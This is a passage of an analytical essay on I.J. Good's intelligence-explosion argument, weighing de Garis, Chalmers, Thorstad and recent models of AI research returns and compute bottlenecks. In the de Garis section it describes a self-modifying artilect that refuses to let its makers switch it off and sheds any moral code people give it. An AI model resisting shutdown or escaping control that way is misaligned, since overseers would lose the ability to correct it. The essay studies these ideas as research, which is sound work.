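The sentence after Good's rhetorical question suggests a division of this kind: "But probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." A *deus ex machina*, or god from the machine, was a god whom ancient dramatists lowered on to the stage to resolve the plot. "In his own image" comes from the account in Genesis of God creating man. Good has just said that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, so the machine that Man constructs can only be the first. The word "but" contrasts that machine, whose design Good can guess, with the later ones, whose designs he can't.

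Nothing in the paper, apart from a stretched reading of the allusion, suggests that each machine will also make the next in its own image. Even for the first machine, Good thought the resemblance only probable, and he allowed that that machine might have no large neural net. In the IBM lecture, he said that how far designers should imitate living things was "the 64-million dollar question". His list of features they might copy began with the vast number of neurons and ended with the many ways drugs affect the brain and with mental illness.

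Good could not guess which principles the machines would devise, but he wrote as though they would devise some. This suggests he expected later machines to contain new ideas, probably along with more and better hardware. He left open whether those ideas would improve the neural net or replace it.

### De Garis's bolder claim

*The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in 1989, was much more explicit. Hugo de Garis, who later headed a group working on artificial brains at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto, used the word "artilect" for an artificial intellect. His subtitle refers to "the Ultra Intelligent Machine", though he does not list Good in his references.

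De Garis separates superiority in quantity from superiority in quality. An artilect would have no obvious limit on its number of components, and its signals would travel about a million times faster than those of neurons. Our genes give the brain a fixed architecture, but an artilect could change its own. It "may discover whole new principles of 'intelligence theory'" and use them to restructure itself. Good declined to guess about this possibility. De Garis states it directly, but says only that it may happen.

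De Garis also suggests that an artilect could arrive at these discoveries through "Darwinian experiments" on itself or parts of itself, making random changes and keeping the more successful results. It could find a machine that used a principle it did not yet understand. Good had called natural evolution wasteful and blind and expected people to do better by choosing intelligently, whereas de Garis expects even superhuman machines to rely partly on chance.

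Random experiments require some way to judge the results. De Garis argues that the top of any artilect's design must contain some structures that no higher structure judges. If the artilect changes those, it has no obvious way to tell whether the change is an improvement. Evolution's standard is survival, and he thinks artilects may have no alternative to it. But survival is a test only if some versions can die, and an independent new artilect might refuse to let its parents switch it off. If the parents let every failed experiment live, the failures would keep using scarce resources forever. De Garis considers three options. The artilects could limit their experiments and stagnate, replace old versions with new ones, or emigrate into space to find more resources.

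This also makes de Garis doubt that people could keep such machines under control. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, but de Garis considers it naive to expect an artilect to obey. Its random changes might erase any moral code that people put into it. He accepts that people will build obedient machines with some real intelligence, but he doesn't count them as artilects, because by his definition an artilect searches for new structures and behaviours. That makes part of his claim true by definition. It is still an open question whether undiscovered principles of intelligence exist for such a search to find, and he gives no evidence that they do.

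### Why the argument does not depend on the answer

Good could leave the matter open because his argument works whether the improvements come from extra hardware, refinement or new principles. Chalmers's proof requires each system to create a more intelligent one, but it does not specify how. If reaching superintelligence takes 49 increases of 10 per cent each, the result is the same whether 30 come from extra hardware, 15 from refinement and 4 from new principles, or all 49 come from refinement.

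Chalmers does consider methods when he asks how people would get from human-level AI to something better. His extendible methods include more than machine learning. If programmers write an AI directly, they can probably improve it in many ways, as they can almost every program. They might also breed AI by artificial evolution, in which a computer varies a population of programs and keeps the best. They can then improve the procedure or run it for more generations, and none of these extensions requires a new principle.

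Simulated brains may not be extendible on their own, but Chalmers suggests that people could run them on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn enough about thinking to use another method. Good's machine would be easier to improve than an exact simulation because its designers would borrow the general plan of the brain but choose the number of units, the attention span and much else. So Good's method could be extendible even if the first machine were in man's own image.

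Improving an existing system can also lead to a new kind of system. Chalmers imagines people who use drugs, surgery or implants to enhance their brains, and who then find better enhancements than we could. But biological cells are slow, and the brain's architecture may limit how far this can go. He expects that eventually either the enhancements will replace the biological core altogether or somebody will design a wholly new system. Good's reluctant machine could change in a similar way as it acquired new equipment.

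The main danger for a series of small improvements is that it gets stuck at a design that no small change would make more intelligent, even if a very different design would be much more intelligent. Making only small changes is called "hill-climbing", by analogy with a climber who only ever steps upward and so can get stuck at the top of a low hill near a mountain.

Chalmers has two reasons to think that this would not stop machines near the human level. The first is that a designer can vary so many features that there are an enormous number of ways to change a design. Suppose that, for each feature, there is an even chance that no small change to it would help. Among designs with ten independent features, about one in a thousand could not be improved by a small change to any one feature. Among designs with a hundred, almost none would be stuck in this way. These illustrative figures make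 the problem look easier than it is, because they apply to designs picked at random. Engineers will already have made the easy improvements to any real machine, so fewer small changes to it would help.

His second reason is "hill-leaping". A designer may see a promising region and go straight to it, without passing through all the designs in between. Such a leap could produce a machine that worked on new principles. Chalmers allows that some regions may be out of reach of any combination of climbing and leaping. He compares them to inaccessible cardinals, infinite numbers so large that mathematicians can't reach them from smaller ones by the usual operations. But he thinks climbing and leaping together could at least take machines far beyond ordinary human capacities.

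Leaping demands more of the designer, who has to recognise a good region before anyone has built a machine there. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) sets out to answer the objection that automated search for processor designs will polish existing ones and miss the great changes. One such change was out-of-order execution, in which a processor carries out instructions as soon as their data are ready instead of in program order. Another was the move from graphics chips to chips designed specially for neural nets.

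The paper argues that AI models able to reason are more likely than people to find such changes, because many fields contain ideas that could transform computer design and few human designers know them all deeply. It adds that automated search has found radically new approaches in Go and chess, and sees no reason in principle why search should not do the same for processors. The argument about breadth of knowledge is stronger, because games are a very easy case for automated search. The paper makes its most confident claims about discoveries within an existing technology. It concedes that a revolutionary change, such as quantum computing, may require physical insights that nobody could reach by reasoning about ordinary digital circuits.

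If machines can design successors that work on new principles, the series can keep improving after refinements to the first design run out. Even if they can only refine the first design, the series can still reach superintelligence, provided that the design can be improved far enough.

Whether later machines are new in kind or better versions of the first affects what evidence a defender of Good's argument can offer. The defender can restrict the proportionality thesis to one architecture, such as the neural net, as Chalmers allows. The history of neural nets is then evidence about whether the next one will be a better designer. That history would be a poor guide to a machine that works on new principles, so the defender would need either a broader class of machines or new evidence.

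Many recent mathematical models of the explosion avoid this difficulty by leaving new kinds of intelligence out. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, they calculate the amount of work that AI can do as

*L* = *C* × *A*,

where *L* is AI labour, *C* is computing power and *A* is how efficiently the AI uses it. Doubling the hardware doubles *C*. Refining the program so that it needs half the computing power doubles *A*. Either way, the result is twice as much labour of the same quality, which resembles Good's idea that designers could trade money for ingenuity. The paper calls rapid growth of this sort an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and notes that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. Because machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent, it treats these models as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

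### The missing rate

In his 1965 passages on the explosion, Good gives no rate for any of these changes. His only hint about pace is the word "gradually", which he applies only to the machine that refuses to design a better one. In the IBM lecture, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. He gave no such estimate for the time from one machine to the next.

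Good came closest when he told the IBM audience that the transition from having no very good machines to having a great many would be very short. He reasoned that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers partly because they would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. "Very short" could mean days or years, and the transition starts before the first ultraintelligent machine exists.

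De Garis thought the machines' improvement might be exponential, because "the smarter the machine, the better and faster the redesigning phase". If each redesign took less time than the one before and improved the machine by at least the same percentage, growth would be faster than exponential, since exponential growth has a constant doubling time.

The size of the steps and the novelty of the machines don't determine how quickly machines improve. A machine that improves itself by acquiring equipment has to wait for each delivery, but one that refines its own program might make a small improvement every few minutes. A new principle might take years to find but then spread to every existing machine in a day if it needed only new software.

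## Whether design ability keeps pace as machines improve

Good's series of machines won't get far, however fast it runs, if each improvement is much smaller than the last. The proportionality thesis rules this out. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, each gain is half the previous one, so even an endless series would produce a total improvement of only about 21 per cent.

That is a severe case. The table shows what happens when the gains shrink more slowly, starting from 10 per cent in every row.

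| Each gain as a share of the one before | Level that the series never passes | Generations to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 49 |
| 99% | about 17,300 times the start | 65 |
| 98% | about 130 times | 144 |
| 95% | about 7 times | never |
| 50% | about 1.21 times | never |

The thesis is strictly true only in the top row, but the next two rows also reach a hundredfold increase, so a defender of an intelligence explosion can accept some diminishing returns. But the result depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink, and nobody can yet measure this precisely enough to tell the 98 per cent row from the 95 per cent row.

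### Turing and the average person

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He still finds the thesis plausible, because a 10 per cent increase in ability would probably lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, and the next gain might then be much larger than 10 per cent. As evidence, he argues that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

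In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He grants that returns can be constant or even increasing in the early stages of a field. But an intelligence explosion needs high returns to continue through many generations of machines, and one early success is no evidence that they will.

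Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they were much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could reply that his argument works for design ability alone. The example would then have to show a better designer producing machines that are also better designers, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person, since his computers suggest that he was far better.

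Both objections succeed. The example also contains no usable number. If the average person designs nothing, Turing's output is infinitely greater in proportion, so we can't infer how much a further 10 per cent of ability would have added. But a bad example doesn't make the thesis false, and Thorstad's reasons for doubting it come mainly from the history of research.

### Ideas that get harder to find

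Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

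The most relevant example is the computer chip. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

Productivity falls partly because people need longer and longer to learn what others have already discovered, and machines might avoid this. Thorstad argues that they can't avoid the main cause, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

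Progress need not slow down when research becomes less productive. Chips kept improving at the same rate for decades because companies kept adding researchers. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, so the number of transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of research. If machines had supplied new researchers in proportion to their transistor counts, research would have grown much faster than necessary to offset its falling productivity.

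The historical data are also less conclusive than they look. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-examined Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research by 5.15 per cent, so each doubling of research came with about 0.27 doublings of productivity. But the two series rise so closely together that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the effect of more research from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out, at the usual statistical standard, that the research they counted had no effect on productivity.

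They think a similar criticism applies to the other industries that Bloom and colleagues studied. One difficulty is deciding whose work to count. For chess programs, the count could include only the few people who work on the best ones or everyone who writes game-playing software, and the smaller group may have grown much faster. Both the eighteenfold fall for chips and the estimate of five doublings depend on such choices.

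### Exponential computing and linear results

Another reason Thorstad expects disappointing returns is that, he argues, performance has grown at best linearly while computing power has grown exponentially. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

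The chess result depends on the scale. Progress is linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of players' strength, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is logarithmic. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains the same number of points each year improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially.

The chess program Stockfish illustrates the difference. The conversion Erdil and colleagues use for it implies that doubling its speed adds about 99 Elo points, which multiplies its odds by about 1.77. Ten doublings make the program 1,024 times as fast, add about 990 points and multiply its odds by about 300. This partly supports Thorstad, since the odds improve less than the speed does, even though they are the more favourable scale. But the odds still grow exponentially if speed does, so he was wrong, at least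 for chess measured this way, to infer that exponential growth in ability would require computing to grow faster than exponentially.

Chalmers had already conceded that his argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore asks for a measure on which a hundredfold increase matches what people would intuitively call superintelligence. Chess ratings can't show whether such a measure exists. The useful measure for an intelligence explosion is how much a machine contributes to designing the next one, and playing strength is at best indirect evidence of that.

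### A model with harder ideas and more researchers

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to recent sceptics by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, which makes demanding assumptions about growth, from a weak version that assumes less. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much less vulnerable to the usual objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change what AI can do enough to matter for safety, and in a short time.

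This is a partial concession to Thorstad, who argues against sustained growth through many orders of magnitude. He in turn allows that falling productivity may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The two sides are closer on the weak version than their papers' titles suggest.

Their other reply is to defend the strong version with data and a mathematical model. Models of this kind go back to the economist Charles Jones's work on growth in 1995. In the notation of Erdil and colleagues, with *L* for research effort, the basic equation is

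growth rate of *A* = θ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

Here *A* is how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and θ (theta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually at most one because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A positive β therefore already accounts for the falling research productivity that Thorstad describes.

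If a fixed number of people do all the research, growth slows as *A* rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, *C*. Then *L* = *C* × *A*, and substituting this gives

growth rate of *A* = θ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates if λ > β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is greater than one, which means the supply of researchers must grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of the problems. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7 per cent, but if β is 0.7, each doubling lowers it by about 7 per cent. Sandberg (2009) reviewed earlier models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and found that even small increasing returns generally led to radical growth.

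The ratio *r* is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares a new estimate of *r* with earlier ones, including those by Davidson and Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Field | Estimate of *r* | Range | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
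| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson took figures from Erdil and colleagues, and a reader found mistakes in their draft. One interval should have run from 0.82 to 2.42, but its lower end was given as 0.082. The reader also noted that the median for linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem, was given as 1.51 when the source had 1.077. Kirk-Giannini corrected the interval and explained that they had meant to use simpler estimates, which divide the growth rate of results by the growth rate of research and depend less on the choice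 of model. The corrections don't change the general picture, but an estimate of 1.08 supports an explosion much less strongly than one of 1.51.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that the returns may be high enough for explosive growth but that the evidence is inconclusive. It cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence.

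The same reader doubted that running more copies of an AI is like hiring more researchers, because the copies would share blind spots and language models have needed exponentially more computing for steady gains in accuracy. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on many tasks at once instead of repeating one. He imagined copying a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain. A company that kept hiring from a limited pool, by contrast, would get weaker and weaker engineers.

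The draft uses γ (gamma) for how closely the supply of researchers follows effective computing power, with a default value of one. If research effort grows only in proportion to *A*^γ, the condition for accelerating growth becomes γλ > β. With an *r* of 1.26, growth still accelerates if γ is 0.8 but not if it is 0.75. Ava's copies therefore don't have to be perfect substitutes for new colleagues, but on the central estimates they can fall only slightly short.

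These calculations also assume that more researchers can make up for a fixed amount of research compute. If they can't, software progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

### More researchers or better ones

The simple model treats an improvement in AI as an increase in the number of researchers. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The objection is relevant to Good's argument because that argument is about machines that are better designers.

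Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks with no increase in the supply of AI labour.

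The conditions for an explosion are

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

A 1 per cent advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η (eta) per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) per cent. σ (sigma), a number between zero and one, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. The lower it is, the more the remaining human tasks slow everything down. The slower of the two kinds of progress, in efficiency or in automation, sets the limit, however fast the other is.

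Tadepalli estimates efficiency mainly from the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with three other estimates, this gives an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The 1.07 in the table is the ratio of these two growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50 per cent of attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software rather than more computing. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do,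 each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. The capability returns come to 3.45, well above one.

In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time, only the capability condition held 37 per cent of the time, and only the efficiency condition held 7 per cent of the time. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the slower kind of progress in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing its true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

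These estimates suggest that AI is gaining new abilities fast enough, but leave doubt about whether each computer will do enough additional work. That is encouraging for Good's idea that better designers build better designers, but the capability estimate is the less direct of the two. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that even a system with an infinite time horizon might lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Such a system might do every familiar research task without mistakes but never think of a new kind of machine.

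### What reaches Good's claim

Thorstad introduces the singularity hypothesis with Good's passage, but he argues against a much more specific kind of growth than the passage describes. The most common model of this growth uses a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

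Forecasts based on hyperbolas have failed before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day, a little over eight billion people were alive. Modern writers usually follow Solomonoff in treating the infinite value as a sign that the model has broken down. Good made no claim about infinity or a date, so these objections don't apply to his argument.

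Linear growth wouldn't refute Good either. Suppose each machine adds a fixed amount of ability, equal to 10 per cent of what the first designers had. A hundredfold increase then takes 990 generations, instead of 49 with compound growth. If each generation took a year, "explosion" would be a poor name for this, but human intelligence would still end up far behind.

Efficiency can keep rising without limit even if ideas get harder to find too quickly for its percentage growth rate to increase. For example, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, efficiency grows roughly as the square of time. Its percentage growth rate keeps falling, but efficiency eventually passes any level. An estimate of *r* below one is therefore stronger evidence against a rapid, accelerating explosion than against Good's prediction that machines would leave people far behind.

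Thorstad's distinction between intelligence and design ability affects Good's argument, but only after the first machine. A successor could be better overall than the machine that designed it and still be a worse designer.

Good's conclusion may also fail if improvement levels off, as it does when each gain is half the previous one. The simple growth equation can't represent this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that diminishing returns never stop progress in such models, but that this results from the type of equation, and other equations do level off. The estimates of *r* come from periods when AI was still improving rapidly, so they give little indication of where a ceiling might be. If the ceiling were only 21 per cent above the starting point, the machines would be only slightly ahead of people.

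## How much of AI design is thought and how much is experiment

A better designer of machines can also be limited by research compute, the computing power used for experiments. Ideas for improving AI systems need testing, and greater intelligence doesn't by itself give the designer more chips to run the tests.

AI may soon make thinking plentiful. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading company's computers could then do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The company would still have to divide its chips between running the AI researchers and running their experiments. Good's design premise therefore raises the empirical question of how much faster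 AI would improve if thinking became abundant while research compute stayed fixed.

For an AI program, the specification is the code and a plan for training it. A tested design also needs experiments, usually training smaller models to see what a change does. Development includes the full training run, which takes the place of manufacture. Millions of artificial researchers could write many specifications, so the dispute is about the other two senses of design.

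### The slowest step

Thorstad takes a simple bound from three economists, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. More generally, suppose experiments take up a fraction *e* of the time and thinking becomes *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

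1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*),

which is never more than 1/*e*.

A research project might take 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and writing code and 40 waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes 46 days. If thinking becomes instantaneous, the project still takes 40 days, so it can never go more than 2.5 times faster. Waiting also takes up a larger share of the project as thinking speeds up, rising from 40 per cent to 87 per cent in the 46-day project. Economists call the general pattern Baumol's cost disease, and Jones calls the slow steps "weak links" in *AI and Our Economic Future*. He points out that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive.

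Yudkowsky guessed that thinking a thousand times faster would speed up AI research about 50 times. With a fixed list of experiments, the bound permits that speedup only if the experiments take up about 2 per cent of research time today.

But a better designer may need a shorter list of experiments. If it needs one experiment where people need ten, the 40 days of waiting become four, and the limit on the speed-up rises from 2.5 times to 25 times. The limit also applies only to the pace of progress, not to how far it can go. A process that runs ten times faster does a decade's work in a year and can then continue.

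Thorstad is therefore right that a single step that is hard to speed up can hold back the rest. How much this matters depends on the size of the step, and he doesn't measure that size for AI research. His reasons for expecting bottlenecks are more general. The best existing algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations.

The full training run is the clearest example of a step that takes time. Chan and colleagues report that it can last three months or more. At three months per generation, a hundredfold increase in capability through gains of 10 per cent would take 49 generations and more than 12 years of training alone. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, it would take seven generations and 21 months of training. Developers can save some of this time by improving an existing model instead of starting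 again, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### How far thinking can replace computing

The bound assumes that thinking can't replace experiments. In practice, researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing their experiments more carefully or stopping unpromising ones early. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how far one input can replace another. Here the inputs are thinking and research compute, rather than the different research tasks in Tadepalli's model. That model leaves out research compute, so its simulations don't account for a shortage of it.

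If the price of researchers rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. When σ is large, the laboratory readily substitutes one for the other.

The usual formula for research effort, *F*, is

*F* = (*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*K* is research compute, *L* is the amount of thinking, and *a* is the weight on compute. *K* and *L* are both set to 1 at today's level. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*). The table shows research effort when compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

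| Amount of thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and more thinking alone can only bring research effort closer to a fixed ceiling. If σ is above one, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. Thorstad's bound is the special case in which σ is 0.5 and compute has a weight of one-tenth, since the formula then reduces to the one for the research project.

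The value of σ also changes the condition for an accelerating explosion. When σ is above one, so that thinking substitutes easily for compute, the condition is still that *r* exceeds one. When σ is below one, ideas have to get easier to find. When σ is exactly one, compute sets no ceiling but can still prevent acceleration, because only the part of research effort that comes from thinking can feed back on itself, so *r* multiplied by (1 − *a*) has to exceed one. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the weight on compute, *a*, at about two-thirds, which cuts the returns to roughly a third of their value and takes them below one. Their estimate for language models, the highest in the earlier table, falls from 1.89 to about 0.63.

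### Two answers from the same laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ at four AI companies. Their 27 observations, one per company per year, cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They combined staff numbers, average pay, the cost of renting chips and estimates of each company's compute use. Researchers became far more expensive relative to compute over the period, so the companies' response should show how easily they could replace one with the other.

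The first version of the analysis compares staff with total research compute and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, plentiful thinking would make up for scarce compute very well.

The second version counts experiments instead, and assumes that a useful experiment must be near the size of the company's largest models. If those models grow tenfold, the same research compute is enough for only a tenth as many experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

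The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In both, pay made up a shrinking share of what the companies spent. In the first version, a growing share went to compute even as it got cheaper, which happens when buyers can replace an expensive input with a cheap one. The second version uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models, and those models grew so fast that this price rose faster than pay. The companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, as buyers do when they can't manage without an input.

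Neither figure is secure. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. σ would come out the same if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, but not if the true ratio changed over the decade.

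The first estimate drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results, but 0.89, unlike the original estimate, is below one, where compute sets a ceiling.

They see merit in both versions. The first has better data. But if only total compute mattered, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

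If the first version is right, an ultraintelligent machine would be far better than people at producing tested designs, much as Good assumed. If the second is right, the machine would write excellent specifications but still have to wait for the same experiments that human designers need. Which version is closer to the truth depends largely on whether experiments have to grow as the models do.

### The height of the ceiling

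Even if σ is below one, the ceiling on the pace of progress might be too high to matter for a long time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this case against an argument from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch AI cited American manufacturing, where σ for workers and equipment is about 0.7. If AI research had the same σ and the inputs had equal weight, an unlimited supply of researchers would make progress only about six times faster. Economists' estimates of σ for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

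The ceiling is very sensitive to σ when σ is close to one, and also to the weight on compute. Forethought uses equal weights throughout. The last column below applies the two-thirds weight from Ho and Whitfill to the same formula.

| σ | Ceiling with a weight of one-half on compute | Ceiling with a weight of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

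Forethought thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. One reason is that studies of manufacturing cover modest changes, typically a doubling of workers relative to equipment, while an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to one, perhaps because people eventually reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful, which fast-thinking machines might do in days.

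The manufacturing studies also count workers without measuring how clever they are, which matters more for Good's argument. Forethought mentions a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee rather than its typical one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that, even among people, better thinking speeds up progress more than extra ordinary thinking does.

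Forethought also argues that a ceiling below ten is implausible, given the many ways abundant researchers could use compute better. This argument is less persuasive because it relies on researchers' impressions of how much compute this would save, which is the point in dispute.

A stronger argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If an algorithm halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Thinking then makes more experiments possible, as well as producing ideas. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that training runs could speed up for the same reason. But Whitfill and Wu note that a better algorithm improves the largest training runs just as much. Developers who use the improvement to train a more capable model gain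 no experiments near the size of that model.

Forethought also has a reply to the objection that AI progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Over the past ten years, those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so such experiments have become scarcer. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed down, but it didn't. The reply is good if the measured progress came from new algorithms rather than from the growth of the training runs themselves.

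### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Researchers measure progress in AI software by how much less compute is needed to train a model to a given level. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho also gives a reason to be suspicious of such figures. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at a tenfold yearly rate the newer one should be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar.

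One explanation is that some inventions become more valuable as models grow. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) distinguish scale-invariant progress, where a better algorithm brings the same gain in ability whatever the amount of compute, from scale-dependent progress, where the gain can be much larger for a developer with more compute. They left measuring the size of this effect to later work.

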